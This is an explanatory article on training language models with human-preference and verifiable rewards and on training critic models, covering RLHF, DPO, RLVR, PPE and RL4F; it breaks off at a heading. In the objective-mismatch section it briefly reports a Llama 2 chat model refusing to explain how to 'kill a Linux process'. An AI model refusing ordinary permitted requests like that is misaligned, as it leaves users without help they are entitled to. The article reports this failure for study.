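# Training language models for human preference and training critics for task success

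## Policies, reward models and critics, and what each can be trained for

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, which teaches it to continue documents. Getting it to answer questions or write code on request takes further training, called post-training. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook first printed in 2026, divides post-training into imitation of example responses, tuning towards human preferences, and reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check. Developers mostly apply these methods to models that write answers, but they can also apply them to a critic, a model that comments on an answer to help a person or another model find its faults.

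For example, a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. A model answers with `return sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the second-to-last element. This correctly gives 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, but for the list 5, 5, 3 it gives 5 instead of 3 because it counts the repeated 5 twice. If each list had a unit test (a small program that calls the function and compares its output with the expected value), the answer would pass the first test and fail the second. Removing duplicates first, with `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, fixes the bug.

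### Imitation, and reward with a leash

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) presents it as part of a common open recipe and describes it as next-token prediction on prompt-response pairs. In the example, a developer would supply the prompt and the repaired line, and training would make each token of that line more probable. The model learns what a good response looks like but is given no examples of responses to avoid, and the procedure doesn't run the code.

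Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The policy (the model whose outputs the training shapes) writes an answer, something outside it returns a number for the whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to itself this process will chase the number anywhere, including into text that scores well and makes no sense. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a cost for moving away from the model they had started with. Later work has largely kept their objective:

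maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes, r is the reward, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The starting checkpoint π₀ is a frozen copy of the model's weights from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π puts more probability on answers that are improbable under π₀. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

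Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep some variety in the outputs and to stop the policy from moving to kinds of text on which the reward is no longer valid. In their own tasks, where people judged only the style of a passage, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has a known exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a different method on this solution. Suppose the starting checkpoint writes only two programs for the example, the faulty line 80% of the time and the repaired one 20%, and the reward is 1 for the repaired line and 0 for the faulty one. With β at 0.5, the best policy writes the repaired line about 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. However, an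 answer to which π₀ gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, and an answer that π₀ almost never produces will rarely appear in training and receive a reward.

### Where the reward comes from

The reward r in the objective can come from any source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes indirectly from people. The SFT model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and raters choose the one they like best. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Reinforcement learning optimises the policy against these scores, which stand in for the raters' judgments. In the example, a rater might compare the faulty one-liner, accompanied by a friendly explanation, with a longer program that handles duplicates but has no explanation. The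 rater's choice depends on what they notice and whether they run the code.

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) targets the same KL-penalised objective without a separate reward model. It trains the policy with a classification loss on pairs of answers, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting checkpoint. The policy does not have to write new answers during training.

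Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective but replaces the reward model with a check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models. Its reward function returns a constant α (set to 10) if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For school mathematics problems, the check extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer. For instructions such as a limit on length, each type of constraint has its own checking function. For code, as *DéjàQ* (2026) notes, the check can be a test suite. The faulty line in the example fails a test, so its reward is 0 regardless of how readable it is.

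A verifiable reward can take more than two values. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave −1.0 to a program that does not compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that runs but fails a test, and +1.0 to one that passes every test. On that scale, the faulty line would get −0.3. All four rewards come from running the program, so they require no human preference judgments.

Developers have combined these stages in different orders. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, released in 2022, with SFT, then trained a reward model, then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. The RLHF Book treats this as the canonical early recipe. The Tülu 3 recipe runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR on about 30,000 prompts, so RLVR starts from a preference-tuned checkpoint. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used RLVR before preference training. It went through a first round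 of SFT, a long stage of RLVR, a second round of SFT on filtered outputs, and a last stage of reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable rewards with scores from preference reward models.

### Four things near the word "critic"

The literature uses "critic" for several components of these pipelines that do different jobs. In the earlier example of the faulty line, a value network might predict a final reward of 0.4 from the half-written answer. A reward model might give the finished answer 1.7, which is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A verifier returns "incorrect". A model that writes critiques explains that the line returns the largest number again if that number appears twice, and suggests removing duplicates before sorting.

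The value network was the first of these models to be called a critic. Reinforcement learning has long paired an "actor", which acts, with a "critic", which predicts how much reward is still to come. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, works this way with language models. An answer's advantage is the reward it ends up with minus the reward the value network had predicted. Training makes the answer's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

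Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm, does not use a value network. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight programs pass the tests and the reward is 1 or 0, each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) calls GRPO "critic-free", meaning that it has no value network. A system that uses GRPO can still include a model that writes critiques, and people have used GRPO to train such models.

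Value networks and reward models are easy to confuse because each can be a language model with an extra layer that outputs numbers. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes them by what they predict. A preference reward model scores a finished answer and learns from comparisons. A value network predicts the expected return from each point in the sequence and learns from the policy's own outputs during reinforcement learning. A reward model's weights can be used to initialise a value network, as the Tülu 3 team did. The network that Le and colleagues call a critic has features of both. It reads a problem and a program and predicts which of four outcomes the tests will produce. It writes no comments, but it supplies token-level scores that weight the training of the code-writing model.

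"Verifier" has a narrow sense and a wide one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines it narrowly, as a function that checks an answer by rule and returns, in the simplest case, 0 or 1. Lambert traces the wide sense to the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in which the "verifiers" are language models trained to predict whether a solution is correct. Such a verifier can be wrong in ways that exact matching against a known answer cannot. A test suite can also miss errors. The faulty line would pass if the only test were the list 3, 1, 2.

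The last kind of model writes critiques in ordinary language. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes one, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which takes a question and an answer, quotes passages of the answer, and comments on what is wrong with each. From here on, "critic" always means a model of this kind, and the other three components keep the names value network, reward model and verifier.

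Some systems do two of the jobs at once. For code generation, *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) has a single model write a short critique and then a verdict token, and uses the probability of "pass" as a score. That model is a critic by the definition here, and its score serves the same purpose as a learned verifier's.

### Two choices that are easy to run together

A critic is also a policy when it is the model being trained. A developer therefore decides separately which model to train and what to reward. Each decision has two main options here, and researchers have tried all four combinations.

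RLHF and RLVR, as described above, both train the model that writes the answer. McAleese and colleagues used the RLHF procedure to train a critic. They sampled several critiques of each answer, had contractors rate them on several attributes and on overall quality, fitted a reward model to the quality rankings, and optimised the critic against that reward model with PPO. In the example of the faulty line, the raters would judge the comment about duplicates, and the reward would not depend on whether anyone later repaired the line.

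In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when its critique led to a working repair. In their method, CTRL, a task model with fixed weights writes a program, the critic reads the problem and the program and writes a critique, and the task model uses the critique to revise the program. A sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) then runs the unit tests, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if the revision passes all of them and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares several critiques of the same program, so a critique that led to `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` becomes more likely relative to one that led to another failure. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) had earlier trained a critic on the same principle in *RL4F*.

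| Model in training | Reward from human preference | Reward from task success |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-writer | RLHF, as in Ziegler and colleagues: raters compare answers, and a reward model fitted to their choices scores new ones | RLVR, as in *Tulu 3*: a checking function gives a reward only to correct answers |
| Critic | CriticGPT, from McAleese and colleagues: raters judge critiques, and a reward model fitted to their ratings scores new ones | CTRL, from Xie and colleagues: the critic earns a reward when the revised program passes every test |

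CriticGPT is a critic trained with RLHF, so RLHF and critic training are not alternatives. Calling a model a critic specifies its role but not what it was trained for. RLHF trains for human preference, but the model being trained can be a policy or a critic.

The columns differ in who or what decides, but the results can be the same. A rater who runs both tests before choosing will often prefer the program that passes, and a rater who knows about the duplicate bug will probably prefer the critique that mentions it. How often preference and correctness differ is an empirical question, and the rate may well vary between answers and critiques.

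Task success is also a less direct measure for a critic than for a model that writes answers. A program can be tested by itself, but a critique is rewarded according to what the task model does next, so the same accurate comment might score 1 with a capable task model and 0 with one that cannot act on it. Xie and colleagues point out that this makes the training signal noisy, because chance affects both the critique and the revision. A critic can be trained more directly on facts about the original program. Cao and He train theirs to predict the test result, score passing programs above failing ones, and name the type of failure. None of these objectives depends on whether the critic's comment leads to a better program.

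The table leaves out the starting checkpoint, a third decision independent of the other two. McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT models in their study and trained it on critiques. Xie and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an openly released, instruction-tuned coding model, and used SFT on critiques before reinforcement learning. A developer could also start from a checkpoint that RLHF or DPO has already tuned to write answers people like, and train it as a critic with CTRL's reward. The preference-tuned model would then be π₀ in the objective, and the KL penalty would keep the critic close to it.

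## What a reward model learns from human preferences, and from correct answers

RLHF on answers and the training of CriticGPT both use a reward model trained on people's choices. The training labels determine what the model's score measures, so the score is not necessarily a grade for quality, though it looks like one. A network of nearly the same design learns something different when its labels record which answers are correct.

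### From choices to scores

Most reward models for RLHF use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that a judge picks item a over item b with a probability equal to a's share of their combined strength. The score r is the logarithm of that strength. For two answers a and b to a prompt x, this gives

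P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Lambert points out that only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no point at which answers become acceptable, and one answer still gets the highest score when every answer to a prompt is wrong.

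Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss over many comparisons:

loss = − log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Minimising the total loss makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. Each label records which answer a rater chose, but not why, or whether the answer was right.

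Giving each answer a single score also limits the patterns of preference the model can express. If 60% of raters choose a over b and 60% choose b over c, the model must predict that 69% will choose a over c, even if most real raters would choose c. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) cite this limited capacity and the subjectivity of preferences as a reason reward models favour long, detailed answers and neglect factual errors. However, a reward model can favour a wrong answer even when the Bradley-Terry model fits the data perfectly.

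### A 60% majority for the wrong answer

Suppose a prompt has two answers, one fluent and wrong, the other terse and correct, and 60% of raters choose the fluent one. Let d be the score of the wrong answer minus the score of the correct one. The average loss per comparison is

−0.6 · log σ(d) − 0.4 · log σ(−d)

This is smallest where σ(d) = 0.6, so d = log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The fitted model scores the wrong answer about 0.41 higher than the right one. It is accurate as a model of preferences, since it correctly predicts that 60% of raters will choose the wrong answer.

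More data of the same kind won't remove the gap. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around 0.41 runs from roughly 0 to 0.8. With 10,000 it runs from 0.37 to 0.45, so the extra comparisons only make it more certain that the wrong answer scores higher. The gap can close or reverse if the raters choose differently, for instance because they have time to check the answers. If only 30% of them chose the wrong answer, d would be −0.85, and the correct answer would score higher.

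This calculation treats the pair in isolation. A real reward model scores all answers with one set of weights, so what it learns from other comparisons affects this pair too. If raters mostly choose correct answers elsewhere, the model may pick up signs of correctness that shrink or reverse the gap. We have to measure how often it still scores the wrong answer higher. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) compared reward models' scores for model-written solutions to GSM8K problems with their scores for the reference solutions. The worst model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had an error rate above 12% and frequently scored incorrect solutions higher, though its next version did substantially better.

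### The same design with correctness labels

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) distinguishes reward models based on preferences between two responses from those that estimate the probability that a response is correct. Models that estimate correctness from the final result are called outcome verifiers or outcome reward models. The idea goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's GSM8K paper.

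Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from this model and labelled each solution correct or incorrect based only on its final number. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For a new problem, the first model generated 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. The verifier did not help when there were few training problems.

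Cobbe and colleagues gave their verifier much the same design as a preference reward model, but had it make a prediction after every token instead of only at the end of a solution. They labeled every token with the outcome of the whole solution. This verifier learned more slowly than one that predicted only at the end, but eventually did better.

Lambert gives the usual loss for such a model as cross-entropy:

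loss = − [ c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p) ]

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and p is the predicted probability that the answer is correct. In the example above, the fluent answer would get the label 0 and the terse one the label 1, regardless of how many raters liked each. Training pushes p towards these labels. If the network cannot distinguish between certain answers, the best p for all of them is the fraction that are correct. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, p can be interpreted without comparing answers. For example, two answers with a p of 0.1 are both probably wrong.

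The labels cause this difference more than the loss does. A developer can also train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, always marking the correct one as chosen. The score then ranks answers by correctness, although it still has no fixed zero. In the example pair, the terse answer would be marked as chosen 100% of the time, and the loss would keep falling as its score rose further above the other answer's.

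Correctness labels also leave things out. Cobbe and colleagues labeled solutions correct if they reached the right number, including some with flawed reasoning. A clear explanation and an unreadable one also get the same label if they end in the same number. The verifier worked well even when it was much smaller than the model writing the solutions, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suggest that it may often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

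### Preference Proxy Evaluations

A reward model trained on preferences may still score correct answers higher than incorrect ones most of the time. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They also asked which measurements of a reward model predict how good a language model will be after training with it.

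Half of PPE tests whether a reward model agrees with people. Its 16,038 comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The votes came from 6,120 people and cover 20 leading models and more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues computed seven metrics on this half, including accuracy, which is the share of comparisons, leaving out ties, in which the reward model scores the user's chosen answer higher. Other metrics test whether the reward model ranks the 20 models in the same order as the users do, or whether it is overconfident.

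The other half tests correctness on five existing benchmarks with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (Python programs) and IFEval (instructions such as length limits). For each prompt, a single language model wrote 32 answers, which makes them harder to tell apart by style. The benchmark's own check marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Frick and colleagues then removed most prompts whose answers were nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect, leaving 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. This half has five metrics, including accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer the correct answer, so they treat this half as a measure of an ideal rater's preferences.

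The reward models of 2024 were weak at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The best, Athene-RM-70B, picked the correct answer in 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On Python programs, InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct one in only 44% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

To find out which metrics predict results, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of Meta's openly released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the preferred one in a training pair, and an answer drawn at random from its ranking became the rejected one. They then ran DPO on each set of pairs and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024 without knowing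 which models they were comparing.

The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored highest, at 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Accuracy on individual human comparisons was the best predictor of these scores. Metrics that compared whole rankings of the 20 models barely predicted them. The average over the five correctness benchmarks also correlated well with the scores, but less strongly, and MATH was the best single benchmark of the five. Frick and colleagues say this gap arises because correctness and human preference don't necessarily align. They also found that a reward model's results on its weakest categories of prompts predicted the scores better than its average did. Overall, they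 report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the users' scores, where 1 would be perfect.

This experiment can't show which metric predicts task success, because it ranked the nine copies by votes and not by how many questions they answered correctly. The votes and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same website as the human half of PPE, which probably favoured that half. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the users' scores for style, the human half became slightly less predictive, while the correctness half remained as predictive as before. With only nine reward models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues add that they tested only one base model, and that an online algorithm such as PPO might need different qualities in a reward model than DPO does.

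### Objective mismatch

Two of the nine reward models, InternLM2-20B-Reward and InternLM2-7B-Reward, came from the same family. The 20B model was slightly better at picking correct answers, with 63% against 60%, but users scored the copy trained with it lower, at 1173 against 1204. Lambert and Calandra argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that such results are to be expected, because RLHF has three parts with separate measures of success. Developers judge a reward model by its agreement with comparisons held back from training, policy training by how much the reward model's score rises, and the finished model by benchmarks or user ratings. Improving one of these measures is not mathematically guaranteed to improve the next.

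Lambert and Calandra call this objective mismatch, a term from a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns to predict its surroundings and then plans with those predictions. There, the most accurate predictor does not always lead to the best actions. In the example of the two answers, the reward model reaches the highest possible accuracy, 60%, by scoring the wrong answer higher. Policy training then raises the average score by making the wrong answer more likely. Both steps succeed by their own measures, but the policy does worse on a test of correctness.

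The example also shows that a reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much raters agree. An accuracy of 60% is the best possible if raters disagree as much as in the example, but poor if nearly all of them agree. Lambert and Calandra report that reward models often reach at most 60–75% on held-out comparisons, and they call for research into the upper limit for different kinds of preference data.

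Lambert and Calandra's position paper relies mainly on known failures, such as a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill a Linux process". PPE tests the link between reward models and final evaluation more directly. Among the reward models Frick and colleagues tested, higher scores on RewardBench, an older, widely used benchmark, were correlated with lower scores from users, while higher accuracy on PPE's human comparisons was correlated with higher scores from users. The mismatch therefore depends on the measure a developer uses, and a better choice can reduce it. DPO removes one of the links by merging the reward model with the policy, but Lambert and Calandra note that the problems of choosing preference data and evaluating the result remain.

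### One reward model, both kinds of label

Researchers still report the two halves of PPE separately, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) does. Newer reward models have improved on both. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million comparisons using only the Bradley-Terry loss. Their main model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.3% on the human half and 83.4% on the correctness half. An earlier Skywork model of the same size and Llama family had scored 62.2% and 62.5%. A single score can evidently predict both human preference and correctness much better than the models of 2024 suggested.

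However, its labels differed from ordinary preferences because Liu and colleagues required annotators to use a search engine when a choice depended on facts, and to have code run when it depended on whether a program worked. Most of the data came from public collections of comparisons. If a reward model trained on the earlier labels agreed with a public label, Liu and colleagues could keep that label without a new judgment. When the two disagreed, language models judged the comparison, using the annotators' choices as examples. In a smaller experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Labels from annotators who had guidance and could use tools raised it by 3.2 points. The average combines preference and correctness tests, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from correctness. Still,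 the result fits the worked example, in which the gap would close if raters chose differently, but not if they made more of the same choices.

A model that only outputs a score cannot work through the problem first. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs labelled by correctness, Liu and colleagues found that their main model picked the better program 78.6% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so every time at its highest setting. Some reward models now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such models on both kinds of label and compared two styles of reasoning. In the "breadth" style, the model judges the answers on many separate qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. In the "depth" style, it solves the task itself, then judges the answers against its solution.

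They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with SFT on example judgments, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct verdict. They call the second stage RLVR, although on preference pairs the "correct" verdict is the one a human gave. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Reasoning style in SFT | Preference, after SFT | Correctness, after SFT | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
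|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After SFT, breadth helped on preference and hurt on correctness, and depth did the reverse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chemistry question where the breadth model chose a wrong answer because it covered more of the options, while the depth model worked out the reaction and chose correctly. After reinforcement learning, the depth model caught up with the breadth model on preference, but the breadth model was still 4.9 points behind the unstructured one on correctness. Solving the task first seems to do little harm on preference, whereas a long list of qualities can distract from whether an answer is right. The model trained on both styles did best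 on both kinds of label, but only by one or two points, which isn't firm evidence when only one base model was tested.

Another approach leaves the preference score as it is and adds checks to it. Peng and colleagues compute the reward as

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

where r_RM is the score of a preference reward model, each aᵢ is the result of a check between 0 and 1, and λ and the wᵢ are weights, all set to 1. A language model decides which checks a prompt needs. One check compares the factual claims of two answers, and the other writes and runs a short program to test requirements such as a word limit. If the preference score were on the Bradley-Terry scale, a passed check would add 1 to the terse correct answer in the example, which would turn its deficit of 0.41 into a lead of 0.59. It would not be enough if more than 73% of raters preferred the wrong answer.

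Peng and colleagues tested this on answer pairs where one answer is factually better or follows the instructions more closely. The preference model alone chose the better answer 56.5% of the time on average, and the combined system did so 72.5% of the time. Removing the factuality check lowered the combined system's accuracy on RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks, from 73.1% to 54.0%. These benchmarks all measure correctness or instruction following, so they don't show whether the combined score still matches people's preferences on matters of taste.

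Developers can also use the two kinds of reward on different prompts instead of combining them. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes verifiable rewards for tasks with a known answer, and a learned preference model with added penalties for open-ended tasks. This removes the need to weigh preference against correctness within a task. But open-ended answers also contain factual claims, and a fluent false statement will lose reward only if the preference model scores it lower or one of the penalties applies to it.

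## RL4F, a critic rewarded for the corrected answer

A critic can learn without a reward model if each training question has a reference answer. In RL4F (Reinforcement Learning for Feedback), Akyürek and colleagues had a task model revise its answer using the critic's feedback, then rewarded the critic based on how close the revision was to the reference. They published the method in 2023, two years before CTRL used unit tests to score revisions.

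Akyürek and colleagues had in mind large commercial models that outsiders can query but not retrain. They used OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, as the task model and kept its weights fixed. Smaller versions of GPT-3 could not make use of critiques. The critic was T5-large, an openly released model with 770 million parameters (the "0.77M" in the paper is a slip), less than 1/200 the size of the task model. The researchers call the method orthogonal to RLHF because it trains a critic for task success and leaves the task model unchanged.

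### One training step

The simplest of their three tasks is to sort a list of 3 to 12 English words alphabetically. For the list "mug, greek, book, house", one training step could go like this:

1. GPT-3 answers "book, greek, house", leaving out a word.
2. The critic reads the original list and the answer, and writes "The word mug is missing."
3. GPT-3 reads the list, its first answer and the critique, along with six handwritten examples of how to revise, and writes a new answer.
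4. A program compares the new answer with the correctly sorted list and returns a reward.
5. PPO adjusts the weights of the critic, and only those.

If GPT-3 adds the missing word in the right place, the reward is 1. If the critic instead writes "The list is correctly sorted" and GPT-3 leaves its answer unchanged, the reward is 0.75. PPO then makes the accurate critique more likely relative to the mistaken approval.

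GPT-3 affects the critic's update only through the reward, so a developer needs its outputs but not its weights. Akyürek and colleagues also set GPT-3 to choose the most probable token at each step of a revision, so the same critique of the same answer should lead to the same revision. This removes part of the noise that Xie and colleagues describe in this kind of training.

The reward measures how good the revision is, not how much it improves on the first answer. Subtracting the first answer's score would not change which critique is best, because it would lower the reward of every critique of that answer by the same amount. Under this reward, when the first answer is already right, the critic earns the highest reward by getting GPT-3 to keep it.

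### Two ways to compare a revision with its reference

For sorting, the reward is one minus a normalised edit distance:

R(y′, y*) = 1 − d(y′, y*) / max( |y′|, |y*| )

Here y′ is the revised list, y* is the correctly sorted list, and the vertical bars give the number of words in a list. The Levenshtein distance d is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. If the correct list has four words and the revised list is missing one, the fix takes one insertion, so the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If all four words are present but two adjacent words are swapped, the fix takes two operations, so the score is 0.5.

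Partial credit gives the critic more to learn from than a reward of 1 or 0, but wrong answers can also score highly. A 12-word list with two neighbouring words swapped scores 0.83 even though it is not in alphabetical order. For evaluation, Akyürek and colleagues also counted exact matches, which give no credit to such a list.

Their other two tasks have no single correct answer. In the planning task, GPT-3 reads a flawed plan for an everyday goal, such as riding the bus, and proposes an edit that inserts, removes or moves a step. In the summarisation task, it answers a question about a passage, often by summarising the plot of a story. The reward for both is the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how much of its wording a text shares with a human-written reference:

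R(y′, y*) = mean( ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L )

ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Akyürek and colleagues chose them because they are quick to compute during training.

ROUGE is only loosely related to whether a summary is correct. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3's summary says that a character "was betrayed by his father Bill", and the revision changes "father" to "friend" after a critique that Bill is not his father. If the reference were simply "he was betrayed by his friend Bill", the uncorrected sentence would score 0.86 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and 0.67 on ROUGE-2, an average of 0.79. Correcting the error would raise the reward by 0.21, and by less in a longer summary, where more of the words already match. Replacing "friend" with "companion" would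 lower the reward by the same 0.21, even though it barely changes the facts.

### The supervised warm start

T5-large had learned from web text and had not been trained to write critiques, so at first it would have produced few worth rewarding. Akyürek and colleagues therefore started with SFT on example critiques, each paired with an input and an answer.

Summarisation had the most human-written training examples, with 14,230 from critiques that researchers at OpenAI had already collected from annotators. The planning data provided 253. For sorting, Akyürek and colleagues generated 40,000 examples with a program. The program took a sorted list and either left it alone or damaged it by moving, replacing, adding, repeating or removing a word. It then attached a matching sentence, such as "The word house is repeated". Most of the lists were undamaged and came with the sentence "The list is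 correctly sorted."

GPT-3's mistakes differ from the ones this program makes, and some GPT-3 answers contain several mistakes at once. Akyürek and colleagues therefore used another 10,000 lists, with answers written by GPT-3, for the reinforcement learning stage. They also tested the supervised critic on its own, without training it on any such answers.

### Sorting: 66.1% against 65.9%

Akyürek and colleagues compared RL4F with several other sources of critiques, including a fixed request, "Improve the answer." Another was MemPrompt, an earlier method that searches a store of past critiques for one that fits the new case. They also used the reference critiques that come with the data, called gold critiques, and treated the results with these critiques as an upper bound.

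| What GPT-3 read before revising | Sorting, exact match (%) | Planning, ROUGE-1 | Summarisation, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answers) | 63.7 | – | – |
| "Improve the answer." | 65.9 | 15.8 | 54.3 |
| Critiques retrieved by MemPrompt | 57.8 | 16.9 | 48.8 |
| Critiques from the supervised critic | 38.9 | 19.4 | 53.2 |
| Critiques from RL4F | 66.1 | 22.1 | 55.1 |
| Gold critiques | 75.9 | 40.7 | 58.3 |

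In sorting, the supervised critic, which had learned only by imitation, lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 63.7% to 38.9% on a test set of 1,000 lists. In one case GPT-3 had sorted 12 words correctly, but the supervised critic's feedback was that "melted" was in the wrong place. GPT-3 moved the word, which made the list wrong. The RL4F critic's feedback was that the same list was correctly sorted, and GPT-3 left it unchanged.

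Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 27 points over the supervised critic, but nearly 25 of those points only recovered what the supervised critic had lost. A critic that approved every list would score about 63.7%, provided that GPT-3 never altered an approved answer, and RL4F beat that figure by 2.4 points. Akyürek and colleagues judged critiques only by the final answers, so we can't tell from the 66.1% how often the critic found a real mistake and how often it just avoided doing harm. *Critique-RL* (2025) later reported that training a critic only on rewards for the final answer can make it overly conservative, so that it encourages the answering model to keep its answers.

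The lead over the bare request is even smaller, at 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 lists. The standard error of each percentage is about 1.5 points, so the sorting results give no reason to prefer a trained critic to a fixed three-word prompt for a single round of revision.

When Akyürek and colleagues fed each revised list back for another critique, RL4F got up to seven more of the 1,000 lists right. Repeating the bare request produced no new correct answers and occasionally scrambled a list that had been correct. The gain is small, but a critic that can indicate when to stop does have an advantage here over a request that always asks for a change.

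Two more obvious alternatives did badly. When GPT-3 wrote its own critiques after seeing a few examples, its accuracy dropped to 21.6%. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to sort the lists directly, on the same training set as RL4F, reached 55.3%. The RL4F critic helped GPT-3 far more than GPT-3's own critiques did, though it is less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

Even gold critiques raised accuracy only to 75.9%, fixing about a third of the lists that GPT-3 had got wrong. Part of the difficulty is that GPT-3 doesn't always apply a correct critique. In another of the paper's samples, GPT-3 had written "injustice" in place of "unjust", and it didn't fix the error even after the RL4F critique pointed this out. That list also had "boosters" after "brasil" and "businessmen", which the critique didn't mention. The critic's training began with examples that had one mistake each, so it may have learned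 to report only one. By the formula above, the uncorrected list scores 0.64 although the critique was true.

### Planning and summarisation

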